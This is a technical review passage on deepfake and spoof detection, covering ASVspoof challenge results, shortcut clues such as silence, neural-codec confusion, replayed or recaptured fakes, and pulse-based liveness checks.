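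The learned combination was clearly the best of the three in new environments, but its error rates rose to between 13.8% and 24.2%. At those rates, acceptance is only about 3 to 6 times as likely for a live talker as for a loudspeaker. That might be useful alongside other evidence, but it would be weak protection for a bank account.

A simulator could in principle supply the variety of rooms that real datasets lack. Neri and Virtanen generated 4,280 short recordings for the four ReMASC arrays, using measurements of how people and loudspeakers radiate sound. Their simulation included background noise, unlike the one used in the 2019 challenge. After training on these recordings alone, the learned combination had error rates of 10.0% to 14.4% on simulated tests, depending on the array. On real recordings, it did about as well as guessing everywhere except in the lounge.

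The researchers then gave the detector the timing differences between neighbouring microphones, measured as phase differences. These depend mostly on the positions of the talker and the microphones, so they should be easier to simulate accurately than a room's materials. Averaged over the arrays, the error rate outdoors fell from 53.6% to 46.1%. The lowest error rate for any array was 19.2%, with six microphones in the lounge, though it varied by about 9 percentage points either way between training runs.

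In the quiet room, the average error rate rose to 59%. A rate above 50% means that reversing every answer would have been more accurate, so something that indicated a replay in the simulation was more common in genuine speech than in replays there. Neri and Virtanen think the most likely cause is that their simulated talkers always stood within 10 degrees of straight ahead, while the real ones spoke from many positions around the room. The simulated noise may also have differed from the real noise, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. It does show that adding noise to a simulation is not enough to close the gap that appeared in 2019.

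## What do detectors of synthetic speech actually measure?

Synthetic speech that a forger injects or uploads never passes through a loudspeaker and a second room, so a detector has to look for traces of the software that produced the voice. In the 2021 ASVspoof challenge, detecting synthetic speech worked far better than detecting replays. But a low error rate shows only that the genuine and fake recordings in one collection differ in some way a detector can use, and that difference may have nothing to do with synthesis.

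### A speech model, a classifier and distorted copies

Most current detectors have two parts. The larger is a speech model, such as wav2vec 2.0, WavLM or XLS-R, already trained on huge amounts of ordinary, unlabeled speech. During this training, software hides parts of a recording, and the model learns to predict what belongs in the gaps from the rest. The trained model turns each fiftieth of a second of audio into a list of numbers (1,024 in a common version of XLS-R) that describes both the words and the sound of the voice.

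The second part, a small classifier, combines these lists into one score for the utterance. It learns from recordings labelled genuine or fake, and developers usually adjust the speech model at the same time. Nobody specifies what a fake sounds like, so training reinforces any pattern that separates the two groups.

Pre-trained models have greatly improved detection. One part of the 2021 challenge tested detectors on compressed speech like that on social media, and the best entry had an error rate of 15.6%. Liu and colleagues report that a later detector with a pre-trained model reached 2.85%, although the challenge's rules did not allow such models.

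Developers also train detectors on distorted copies of recordings. They add noise or echoes, compress the audio or change its speed, and keep the original label of "genuine" or "fake". Clues that compression destroys, or that noise adds to both genuine and fake speech, then become less useful to the detector. This helps only against misleading clues that the chosen distortions disturb. Teams in the challenges usually also average the scores of several detectors.

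### Silence as a clue

The organisers of the 2021 challenge found that silence was a misleading clue in their data. Most of the genuine recordings had long silences at the start or end. Voice conversion, which changes the voice in an existing recording, kept these silences, while text-to-speech output, which is generated from written words, lacked them. When Liu and colleagues cut the silences out of a hidden set of test recordings, the ten best detectors did much worse, especially on text-to-speech.

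The researchers then tried a "detector" that ignores the voice and scores each recording by how much of it is silent. The table compares its equal error rate with that of the challenge's best detector. Each row uses the same fakes but takes the genuine recordings from a different source. The silence figures are for uncompressed recordings only.

| Source of the genuine recordings | Best detector | Share of silence alone |
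|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.55% | 10.4% |
| Voice Conversion Challenge 2018 | 23.4% | 44.2% |
| Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 | 17.0% | 51.1% |

The detectors had been trained only on the ASVspoof 2019 collection. Both methods worked much better on genuine recordings from that collection than on genuine recordings from others, where the share of silence was almost useless. The fakes' scores hardly depended on their source, but genuine speech from other collections scored consistently lower. The detectors had partly learned to recognise one collection of genuine recordings, so they rated other genuine speech as more likely to be fake.

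When both the genuine speech and the fakes came from the 2019 collection, classifying recordings by their share of silence gave an error rate of 25%. The best detector's error rate was 0.33%, so it must have used other clues too.

As with replays, the noise within a pause is a more legitimate clue than the pause's length, which a forger can easily change. *What Survives the Codec Shift* (Xu, 2026) compared 12 ways of describing a recording. Statistics on the sound left after software removes the voice worked best on fakes made with unfamiliar technology. Those statistics could reflect the absence of a real room in the fakes, or merely that the genuine and fake recordings came from different sources.

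### ASVspoof 5

The organisers wanted much more varied data for the next challenge, ASVspoof 5, whose full results Wang and colleagues published in April 2026. Earlier collections contained about 100 people in studio conditions. ASVspoof 5 uses audiobook recordings by almost 2,000 volunteers, each with their own room and equipment. Outside contributors made the fakes and, according to an earlier paper by Wang and colleagues, tested them against stand-in detectors.

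*Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) lists fakes from eight text-to-speech systems in the training set and from five more in the development set, along with three voice conversion systems. The final test has 16 different attacks. In the contest for stand-alone detectors, it contains about 139,000 genuine and 542,000 fake utterances. Only the final test includes compressed speech.

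The 53 teams could enter under two conditions. In the closed condition, they could train only on the challenge's own data. In the open condition, they could use other data and pre-trained models, as long as these did not include the speakers or utterances in the final test. Such overlap is hard to rule out, because pre-trained models and speech generators often learn from the same public recordings.

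Wang and colleagues rank the stand-alone detectors by

$$\text{cost} = 1.90\,P_{\text{reject genuine}} + P_{\text{accept fake}}$$

at whichever threshold makes the cost lowest. A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1. Pre-trained models lowered the costs considerably, and the improvement was especially clear for speech that had passed through EnCodec, a neural codec. In the closed condition, the best team had a cost of 0.35 on this speech and the next best 0.55. Since the cost can't exceed 2.9 times the equal error rate, even the best team's error rate must have been at least 12%. In the open condition, the three best teams all had costs below 0.2.

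Seven of the 16 attacks were adversarial, meaning the forger had altered the fake specifically to mislead a detector, a voice authentication system or both. In the closed condition, a filter aimed at detectors made the fakes from one text-to-speech system substantially harder to recognise. In the open condition, the gap between adversarial and ordinary attacks was much smaller, perhaps partly because a filter that misleads a stand-in detector may not mislead one with a different design.

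The hardest attack to detect in the closed condition was MaryTTS, which also used the oldest technology. It is a concatenative system, which cuts recordings of a real speaker into small pieces and joins them to form new sentences. Two modern systems that can clone a voice from a short sample were the easiest to detect. This makes sense if the detectors relied mainly on the marks of a neural vocoder, as *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* argues most do. Each piece of MaryTTS speech is a real recording with capture traces, and the evidence of forgery lies mostly at the joins and in the unnatural rhythm.

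In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect, and the hardest was YourTTS, a freely available voice-cloning system. A model that has learned how speech normally continues may easily detect the joins in MaryTTS's speech, though the organisers did not test this explanation.

### The same detectors on other collections

After the challenge, the organisers asked the five best teams in the open condition to run their detectors on older collections, and four agreed. Each test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake utterances. The table gives equal error rates in per cent, with the teams' code names.

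| Test data | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| ASVspoof 2019, injected speech | 16.3 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 26.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone speech | 15.7 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, online speech | 11.6 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| In-the-Wild, celebrities and politicians | 14.7 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 6.9 |

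The detector T27 was about 29 times as likely to accept genuine speech as a fake on ASVspoof 5, but only about 5 times as likely on the 2019 data. Newer generators cannot be the cause, because most of the collections on which the detectors did worse are older than ASVspoof 5. The detectors had error rates above 10% even on fakes from 2015.

Wang and colleagues also trained a simpler detector on ASVspoof 5 alone, again using a pre-trained speech model. Its error rate on ASVspoof 5 was 10.6%, much higher than the leading teams' rates, but on In-the-Wild it was only 2.5%, lower than all four leading teams' rates. The comparison is rough because the leading teams' detectors ran on a smaller sample, but it suggests that some of their advantage came from fitting the challenge's data closely.

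Across 14 collections, the simpler detector's error rate ranged from 1.5% to 25.6% and averaged 11.7%. Adding the 2015 and 2019 training data left the average unchanged.

### The best ranking with an unusable threshold

The top-ranked detector in the open condition, from team T45, had the lowest error score when the organisers chose its threshold using the correct answers, but with a threshold fixed in advance it did no better than a program that accepts every recording as genuine.

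The fixed threshold assumes that a score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Given the weight of 1.90 on rejected genuine speech, the detector should accept a recording if

$$\log \text{LR} \ge -\log 1.90 \approx -0.64$$

T45 separated genuine and fake speech very well, but its scores were on the wrong scale for the rule. They ran from 0 to 1 and were probably estimates of how likely the speech was to be genuine. The rule accepted any score above −0.64, so it accepted every fake.

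The organisers converted each score $y$ to $\log\frac{y}{1-y}$, which greatly lowered the cost at fixed thresholds. For example, a score of 0.1 becomes −2.2, so the rule rejects it. The challenge encouraged likelihood ratios but did not require them, and T45's ranking did not depend on the scale.

Even this conversion is not always enough. If a classifier estimates probabilities perfectly for its training data, then

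$$\log\frac{y}{1-y} = \log\text{LR} + \log\frac{\text{genuine recordings in training}}{\text{fakes in training}}$$

The ASVspoof 5 training set has 8.7 fakes for every genuine recording. If a recording is equally consistent with being genuine or fake, a detector trained on that set should give it only about a 10% probability of being genuine. Developers can correct this by balancing the training data or by subtracting the offset that the imbalance adds to the detector's scores. Team T27 instead used logistic regression, which can fit both the scale and the offset of the scores to labelled recordings, and the team's scores worked well at fixed thresholds.

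Even a carefully calibrated detector will reject too much unfamiliar genuine speech if that speech gets lower scores, as it did in 2021. The simpler detector trained on ASVspoof 5 had an error rate of 15.2% when all 14 collections shared one threshold, and an average of 11.7% when each had its own.

### Generator-like marks in genuine speech

A neural codec compresses speech with two networks. The encoder turns the sound into a sequence of code numbers, called tokens, and the decoder turns the tokens back into a waveform. Engineers developed these codecs to save bandwidth, but many speech generators now use them too. A language model generates a new sequence of tokens, and the codec's decoder turns it into sound. A genuine voice message and a fake may therefore pass through the same decoder and carry the same marks.

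For *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026) made fakes with six codec-based generators and trained two detectors on some of them. Error rates were about 10% when the genuine speech was uncompressed, and between 20% and 22% when it had also passed through a neural codec. The codecs used in the training fakes caused the most errors, because the detectors had learned to treat those codecs' marks as signs of forgery.

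Developers can include compressed genuine speech in the training data, but they have to decide how to label it. For one detector, labelling speech compressed with EnCodec as genuine lowered the error rate on such speech from 24.5% to 6.6%, while labelling it as fake raised the rate to 36.8%. Neither choice improved the detection of codec-based fakes overall. The trade-off was clearer with Mimi, a codec designed mainly for speech generation. Labelling its output as genuine lowered the error rate on compressed genuine speech from 31.0% to 13.2%, but raised the error rate on fakes from a generator that uses Mimi from 7.5% to 14.3%.

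*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* shows how large this conflict can become. The researchers passed both genuine and fake speech from older collections through seven neural codecs. They also tested detectors on fakes from codec-based generators. Three of the detectors give a good picture of the results (equal error rates in per cent):

| Detector | ASVspoof 2019, uncompressed | ASVspoof 2019, after neural codecs | Codec-based fakes |
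|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R-SLS, conventional training | 0.2 | 6.2 | 24.3 |
| XLS-R-2B, learned from codec output labelled as fake | 0.2 | 30.2 | 3.7 |
| PCL-NET, trained to ignore codecs | 1.1 | 5.2 | 31.3 |

The second detector is excellent at finding codec-based fakes but unreliable on compressed speech, while the third handles compressed speech well but often misses codec-based fakes. PCL-NET, the researchers' own design, is trained to produce nearly the same description of a recording before and after compression. The researchers say it remains competitive at detecting codec-based fakes, but on this test it did worse than the same network with ordinary training, which had an error rate of 21.8%. On a second test, the error rate fell from 29.4% to 23.1%. A detector that ignores the decoder's marks has to rely on the tokens the language model generated, which may differ less from real speech.

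Different codecs cause different detection errors. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) compressed only the genuine speech and only the fakes in separate tests. At low data rates, EnCodec and another codec, DAC, made genuine speech look fake, while X-Codec mostly hid the marks of fakes. When DAC compressed both kinds of speech to 0.5 kilobits per second, an extremely low rate, one detector had an error rate of 63%, worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues then left the codec's original networks unchanged and added small ones trained to preserve the information this detector used. Its error rate fell to 14%, and two other detectors also improved. This fix would help only if the makers of phones and messaging apps adopted such codecs.

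Speech enhancement causes similar confusion. Some restoration programs generate a clean version of the speech from a neural network's description of it, rather than only filtering out noise. In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) tested a detector trained on speech that had been altered by software to change the voice quality, for instance by making it breathy or creaky. The detector recognised only about 12% of restored genuine recordings as genuine. After the researchers added restored speech to the training data, it recognised 88%.

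One detector was trained to classify speech separately by whether it came from a person and by whether software had later changed its voice quality. In one test on ASVspoof 5 speech, it was much better at detecting the processing than at detecting whether a person had spoken. It almost never confused altered and unaltered speech, but it classified 34% of the altered genuine recordings as synthetic, compared with 5% of the unaltered genuine ones.

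ASVspoof 5 counts speech as fake only if text-to-speech or voice conversion produced it, regardless of any codec applied later. Its organisers acknowledge that codecs and enhancement are narrowing the difference between genuine and fake speech, and that the definition of a fake may have to change.

### RADAR and WildSpoof

Two challenges in 2026 tested detectors under messier conditions. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them. Its final test contained 102,726 utterances in English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, with fakes from ten commercial and open-source systems. The organisers altered both genuine and fake speech with a random series of changes, such as compression, music, reverberation and dropouts. In three quarters of cases, they also removed at least half of the silence at the start and end, which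 made the length of the silence a much less useful clue.

The top four teams had equal error rates of 5.1%, 5.7%, 8.0% and 9.1%. The organisers' baseline, which combined wav2vec 2.0 with a widely used classifier and was trained on ASVspoof 2019, had a rate of 42.6%. The baseline used both pre-training and distorted copies, so these were not enough by themselves. The teams could choose their own training data, but Luong and colleagues do not yet know which choices led to the lower error rates.

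The best result may also be somewhat optimistic. About half of the genuine speech came from Common Voice, a public collection that many teams may have used in training. The organisers compressed audio with MP3, AAC and Opus but not with neural codecs, so the test did not include the conflict described above.

*WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice authentication test in which a system had to accept the right person and reject both other people and fakes. The data include about 150,000 genuine utterances by 1,251 speakers, with their original background noise and reverberation, and about 2.4 million fakes from 23 systems, according to *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026). The fakes came from text-to-speech systems trained on real-world recordings. Such systems can learn to imitate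 noise and reverberation along with the voice, so a detector cannot simply treat clean speech as fake.

A system trained on the same collection could still detect the fakes easily. Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*, report an equal error rate of 0.16% for their fake detector, but found that generalisation to unfamiliar data such as ASVspoof 5 remained a critical problem. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this problem in *BUT Systems for WildSpoof Challenge*. They combine speech models with general audio models, and during training they vary the statistics of the models' output to imitate unfamiliar vocoders and recording conditions.

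## What happens when a fake is played or displayed and recorded again?

Television once broadcast a deepfake of President Putin declaring martial law. According to *Through the Lens* (Tariq, Heo and colleagues, 2025), someone filmed the screen with a phone, and the footage then spread on X. The camera leaves genuine marks in such a video, which are good evidence that a phone filmed a screen but no evidence that Putin gave the speech.

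When someone plays or displays any fake and records it again, the capture traces are evidence of the last recording, not of the event the fake seems to show. The triangle test can't help because it detects copied camera noise, and re-recording a fake doesn't involve copying any.

*Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) separates three cases: photographing a real scene, photographing an existing image, and photographing a real scene that contains an image. A photo of a street with a generated picture on a billboard belongs to the third case. It accurately records the street, but cropping it to the billboard makes it an ordinary recapture.

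Researchers label re-recordings in two ways. In voice authentication, any replay is a spoof, even if the voice is human, because the customer isn't there. Researchers who study synthetic media usually keep the label of the original, so a replayed human voice still counts as genuine. A detector that accepts this replay as genuine is therefore correct under the second convention but wrong under the first.

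### Synthetic speech through a loudspeaker

Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested whether playing a synthetic voice aloud hides it from detectors. They played human recordings and the output of four speech generators and recorded them again, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The resulting dataset, *ReplayDF*, contains 132.5 hours of audio in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Spanish, half of it human and half synthetic.

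All six public detectors tested did worse on the re-recordings than on the original files. The best was W2V2-AASIST, which adds a classifier to the speech model wav2vec 2.0, and its equal error rate rose from 10.6% to 24.8%. The researchers retrained it on five other collections in turn. The best retrained version had an error rate of 4.7% on the originals and 18.2% on the re-recordings.

The table shows how often that version was right at a fixed threshold. The last column is for a detector also trained on simulated playback.

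| Speech | Original files | Re-recorded | Re-recorded, with playback training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Bark | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
| VITS | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| XTTS v1.1 | 100% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
| XTTS v2 | 100% | 59.4% | 73.6% |

The first row is a control. Playback barely changed how often the detector accepted human speech, so the detector got worse mainly because it accepted more fakes. It accepted human speech about 11 times as often as fakes in the original files, but only 2.2 times as often in the re-recordings.

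As a second control, the researchers added three kinds of artificial hiss to the original files, 15 to 40 decibels weaker than the speech. Accuracy changed by at most about 3 percentage points for any generator and not at all for human speech, so hiss of that strength can't explain the losses. The loudspeaker, echoes and microphone are the more likely cause, because they alter the speech itself and can smear or remove the fine traces that a generator leaves. The test did not include other background sounds, such as traffic or voices.

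Detection also tended to be worse where the re-recording sounded worse. Across the setups, accuracy correlated at 0.51 with a standard measure of speech quality, so quality accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Detectors trained on some older collections made the opposite error, calling nearly everything in ReplayDF fake, including human speech. Müller and colleagues explain that poor sound quality was associated with fakes in those collections.

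The playback training used the impulse response of each setup, which is roughly what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single sharp click. Software can apply this response to any clean recording. The error rate on re-recordings fell from 18.2% to about 11%, still five times the retrained detector's rate of 2.2% on original files. The 11% is probably optimistic, because the responses came from the same 109 setups as the test recordings, and a real attacker would use different equipment. An impulse response also leaves out the loudspeaker's distortion.

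Adding echoes in software raises detectors' error rates less than playing a fake aloud and recording it again. *Room Impulse Responses help attackers to evade Deep Fake Detection* (Luong, Truong and colleagues, 2024) applied measured room echoes to synthetic speech. One strong detector's error rate rose from 2.3% to 4.0%, and another's from 2.8% to 5.9%. After the first was trained with a large variety of artificial echoes, its error rate on the same fakes was only 2.5%. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they used different speech, but software echoes are clearly a poor substitute for a real loudspeaker and microphone.

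### Judging replay and synthesis together

A natural response is to run a replay detector alongside a synthesis detector and reject whatever either one flags. Their weaknesses seem complementary, so a fake that escapes one should often be easier for the other to catch. In the 2021 ASVspoof challenge, replays were harder to detect when the attacker had better equipment, while in ReplayDF, worse re-recordings tended to hide synthesis better.

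Using both detectors together increases false alarms. If each has an error rate of 20% and their errors are independent, a replayed fake gets past both only 4% of the time, but together they reject 36% of live speech. Replayed synthetic speech may also carry fewer signs of replay than a replayed recording. It has not passed through an earlier room or microphone, so it lacks the double reverberation of an ordinary replay unless the generator has imitated one.

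For *EchoFake*, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) built a dataset of human speech, synthetic speech, and replays of each. They trained detectors on all four kinds, with 16 combinations of devices, room and distance. In those conditions, the best detector separated directly recorded human speech from the other three kinds with an equal error rate of 0.27%. The rate rose to 11.9% with new speakers, generators, rooms and devices. On this harder test, the detector flagged 97% of replayed fakes but only 68% of replayed human speech, and wrongly rejected 12% of direct human speech. Replayed human speech has no traces of synthesis and was much harder to catch, so those traces must have survived playback well enough to help.

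A year later, *ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presented a detector with two branches, one that classifies the voice as human or synthetic and another that detects whether someone has replayed it. The second branch also receives a conventional description of the sound's spectrum. On the harder EchoFake test, the detector's error rate was 3.05%, compared with 7.3% for a similar network without the two branches. Removing the extra spectral information raised the detector's error rate to 8.1%, so evidence of replay improved its accuracy a great deal.

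The detector did much worse on ReplayDF, which it had not trained on. Choosing among the four labels, it had F1 scores of 38% for replayed human speech and 40% for replayed fakes. Random guessing would give about 33%. ReplayDF contains no directly recorded speech apart from the source files, and He and colleagues report no equal error rate for it, so these scores don't show how many replays would have passed as live.

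They also recorded about 185,000 replayed fakes in Chinese, using 90 pairs of loudspeakers and recording devices. After training on part of this collection, their detector correctly labelled 97% of replayed fakes from new generators, 83% from new devices, and 74% when both were new. The similar network without the two branches did almost as well with new devices. All of these figures may be too high, because the replayed fakes used in training came from this collection while the other three kinds of speech came from the company's internal data. The detector could therefore have learned to recognise the collection itself. The test contained only replayed fakes, so it did not measure false alarms.

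Joint detection therefore looks promising for a bank if the attacker's equipment resembles the training equipment, because a bank can reject anything that isn't live. It is much less useful to a journalist who has a phone recording of a voice message and wants to know whether the original speaker was human.

### Marks of a photographed screen or print

The best-known mark of a photographed screen is moiré, a pattern of wavy, often coloured bands. It appears because the screen and the camera's sensor both have regular grids of pixels. If the image of one screen pixel is $p$ sensor pixels wide, and $p$ is close to 1, the two grids drift out of step and back again over a distance of

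$$P = \frac{p}{|p-1|}$$

sensor pixels. When $p$ is 1.05, 20 screen pixels cover 21 sensor pixels, and the pattern repeats every 21 pixels. A slight change in distance or angle changes $p$, which is why the bands bend and shift. *DSDNet* (2025) adds that the camera's image signal processor amplifies them.

A second pattern comes from flicker. Many screens control their brightness by switching on and off very quickly, and most phone cameras read the sensor row by row, so some rows catch more light than others and the picture shows bands. *Combined Flicker-banding and Moire Removal for Screen-Captured Images* (2026) presents 3,000 pictures with both flicker bands and moiré, taken from LCD, LED and OLED screens.

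Prints share several marks with screens, though they don't flicker. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues, 2026) lists shifted colours, uneven lighting, reflections, softer edges and two rounds of tone adjustment. The picture has usually also been compressed twice, and the old grid of JPEG blocks rarely lines up with the new one. Screens and prints are also flat, which a single photograph may not show but a phone's depth sensor can detect. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) suggests storing depth data with each picture as evidence. This would help little with a photographed document, which is supposed to be flat.

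The forger can partly control most of these marks. Tariq and colleagues note that moiré is weaker on OLED screens than on older types of screen and fades as the camera moves away.

*On-Device Watermarking* argues that detecting recaptures is a much narrower and easier problem than detecting all AI-generated content. Sood and colleagues describe an early method that recognised over 99% of recaptured pictures from two measurements of edge blur, though only with LCD screens and under controlled conditions. They also list a commercial app, VeraSnap, with a detection rate above 96% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If one picture in 100 were a recapture, only about 16% of the pictures such an app flagged would be recaptures.

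Detecting recaptures is harder when the material differs from what a network was trained on. *Receipt Replay OOD* (Vinogradov, 2026) trained three networks to recognise identity documents shown on a screen, then tested them on shop receipts. The figures below are the probability that a network ranks a random recapture as more suspicious than a random genuine photograph. Guessing gives 50%.

| Network | Identity documents | Receipts |
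|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 90% | 48% |
| Pre-trained on labelled photographs | 88% | 65% |
| Built on DINOv2, a large pre-trained image model | 87% | 82% |

The networks performed almost equally well on familiar documents, so those results couldn't be used to predict which would fail. The first had probably learned something about the documents or how the dataset's makers photographed them, since the physics of a screen doesn't change when it displays a receipt. The dataset is small, with 497 genuine photographs and 804 recaptures made with three phones and two laptops.

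Even a reliable recapture detector would not show whether the original was genuine. People photograph screens and prints for ordinary reasons, and a phone picture of a genuine newspaper photo has the same recapture marks as a phone picture of a fake one.

### Generated pictures after recapture

In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 specialised detectors and 10 vision-language models could still recognise generated pictures after physical recapture. They recaptured 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures, in equal shares, by scanning prints and by photographing prints, screens and projections. A recaptured real photograph kept the label "real".

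In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) later tested newer image models, such as DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2, on the same dataset. They left each model unchanged and added only a very simple classifier. The table combines results from both papers. The likelihood ratios are for pictures that the detector accepts as real.

| Detector | Generated pictures recognised, original | Generated pictures recognised, recaptured | Likelihood ratio, original | Likelihood ratio, recaptured |
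|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 98% | 2% | 52 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 69% | 25 | 2.5 |
| DRCT-ConvB | 94% | 64% | 15 | 2.7 |
| DINOv3 | 93% | 65% | 14 | 2.7 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 94% | 72% | 13 | 2.8 |
| AIDE | 79% | 76% | 3.8 | 3.5 |

SAFE was the most accurate of the specialised detectors at recognising generated pictures in their original form, but it failed once they were recaptured. The share recognised by two other detectors, DIRE and DNF, fell from about 90% to below 2%. All three still accepted nearly all the recaptured real photographs, the same pattern as with replayed speech. Erasing the fine traces of generation was apparently enough to make a generated picture pass as real.

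AIDE lost very little accuracy on recaptured pictures. Li and colleagues attribute this to its CLIP features, which describe a picture's content, and that content survives recapture. But AIDE was much less accurate to begin with, and it wrongly rejected about a fifth of the real pictures. Its likelihood ratio of 3.5 is weak evidence, though none of the others in the table did better on recaptured pictures. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its result may not hold for current vision-language models.

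People had similar trouble with recaptured images. In Li and colleagues' test with 192 participants, viewers recognised 65% of generated everyday scenes in the original files and 42% after recapture. Seeing a couple of examples first raised recognition of the recaptured scenes to 63%. For recaptured pictures of wars, disasters and similar subjects, it raised recognition only from 29% to 38%.

### Filmed deepfakes and software imitations

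In the corresponding video experiment, Tariq and colleagues played 802 real and deepfake clips on four monitors, none of them OLED, filmed them with two phones under two lighting conditions, and ran 15 detectors on the recordings. The probability that a detector ranked a random fake above a random real clip fell by about 10 percentage points on average, and from 95% to about 84% for the best detector. Lighting made little difference, and performance fell most with the two monitors that had the coarsest pixels.

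The researchers also added moiré patterns to videos with two software methods, which allows a comparison with real filming:

| Detector | Original | Filmed from a screen | First software method | Second software method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossler C23 | 78% | 82% | 83% | 75% |
| MAT | 77% | 69% | 55% | 62% |
| CADDM | 73% | 73% | 87% | 81% |

Moiré added by software reduced MAT's performance more than real filming did, and it seemed to improve CADDM's, which real filming left unchanged. A detector's score on simulated recaptures is therefore a poor guide to its performance on real ones, and the same caution applies to the simulated printing and scanning in *WildFakeToolBench*.

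Removing the moiré before running the detectors increased the average loss from about 10 to nearly 15 percentage points, even though the cleaned videos looked better. Tariq and colleagues conclude that the restoration software removed some of the deepfakes' own traces along with the moiré.

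## Are a pulse, a breath or a moving face harder to fake?

Liveness detection looks for signs of a living body, such as skin texture, a heartbeat or a turn of the head on request, rather than for the attacker's screen or loudspeaker. A forger who can't generate these signs may still be able to take them from a real person.

### Skin, breath and the shape of a throat

Skin scatters some light beneath its surface, while paper, glass and silicone reflect light differently. Software can look for these differences in a single picture. To measure depth reliably, a system needs several views of the face or a sensor that times the return of infrared light. Some systems also flash coloured light and check how the face reflects it.

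Voice systems can check for breath. The consonants "p" and "b" release a small jet of air, which a microphone a few centimetres from the mouth records as a low thump. A loudspeaker moves air back and forth without producing a jet. The test doesn't work if the talker stands further away, and a recording made close to the victim's mouth can pass it because the recording already contains the thump.

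Another test estimates the shape of the vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips. In its simplest form, it is a tube closed at one end, with resonances at

$$f_n = \frac{(2n-1)\,c}{4L}$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound and $L$ the length of the tube. For a length of 17.5 centimetres and a speed of 350 metres per second, the resonances are at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 hertz. The tongue and lips narrow the tube in places and shift these frequencies. A detector can work backwards from the sound to the shape, and flag speech that no human throat could produce. The estimate is uncertain because different shapes can produce almost the same sound. Replayed human speech passes because a human throat did produce it. A generator trained on human speech learns its resonances too, so the test should become less useful as generators improve.

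### From a face video to a pulse

Researchers have studied the heartbeat more closely than most signs of life. Each beat pushes blood into the skin, and blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so the face changes colour slightly. Measuring this colour change from a distance with a camera is called remote photoplethysmography (rPPG).

*High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (Seibold et al., 2025) describes a typical procedure for measuring heart rate from video. Software first tracks points on the face and warps every frame to a fixed mesh of 918 triangles, so that each patch of skin stays in the same place. It averages the colour of the face in each frame and combines the red, green and blue values to suppress changes in lighting. It then keeps only frequencies between 0.7 and 3 hertz, or 42 to 180 beats per minute, and takes the strongest as the heart rate. The researchers also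 measure the background and subtract its spectrum from that of the face, which removes noise from the camera and compression.

A common way to combine the colours, called CHROM, is

$$S = X - \alpha Y,\qquad X = 3R-2G,\qquad Y = 1.5R+G-1.5B$$

Each colour is divided by its average over time, and $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of $X$ divided by that of $Y$. If the light becomes 2% brighter, all three colours rise to 1.02, and so do $X$ and $Y$. When lighting causes most of the variation, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the change cancels out. If a heartbeat also lowers green by 0.005, $X$ becomes 1.03 and $Y$ becomes 1.015. With $\alpha$ taken as 1, $S$ is 0.015, which is three times the change in green and includes none of the change in brightness.

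Heart rate measurements are less precise when the video is shorter. In a preliminary test by Seibold and colleagues, the error had a standard deviation of 1.4 beats per minute with 10 seconds of video and 4.2 with 5 seconds.

### Deepfakes with a heartbeat

The original argument for using the pulse was that a generated face has no blood, so it should have no pulse. In *FakeCatcher*, Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2019) claimed that biological signals are "neither spatially nor temporally preserved in fake content" and reported accuracies of 91% to 96% on four collections of videos. On the Celeb-DF-v2 collection, a later detector, DeepFakesON-Phys, ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video 99.9% of the time, according to Harraq and Aldwairi's *PulseGuard* (2026).

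There was already a sign that something other than a pulse distinguished real videos from fake ones. Seibold and colleagues point out that the FakeCatcher researchers separated the two better with frequencies above 4.68 hertz (over 280 beats per minute) than with those of a human heart.

Seibold and colleagues filmed 12 people in a studio and recorded the heartbeats of some of them with medical sensors. They then made face swaps, which replace the face in a "driver" video but keep its expressions and head movements. The heart rate measured from the video differed from the driver's true rate by an average of 1.8 beats per minute in the genuine videos, 1.9 in fakes made with one program and 3.2 in fakes made with another. Nearly all the participants had resting rates between 60 and 90, so always guessing 75 would also have been fairly close. The shape of the pulse signal in the fakes also usually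 followed the driver's, with moderate to strong correlations, which is better evidence that the driver's pulse carried over.

Nobody had added these heartbeats deliberately. A face-swap program redraws the face of the person in the driving video frame by frame and tries to match its colour and shading. The pulse slightly changes that colour, so the program can copy it too. Peter Eisert, one of the researchers, told BBC Science Focus that the real person's pulse "can now be transferred to the deep fake video".

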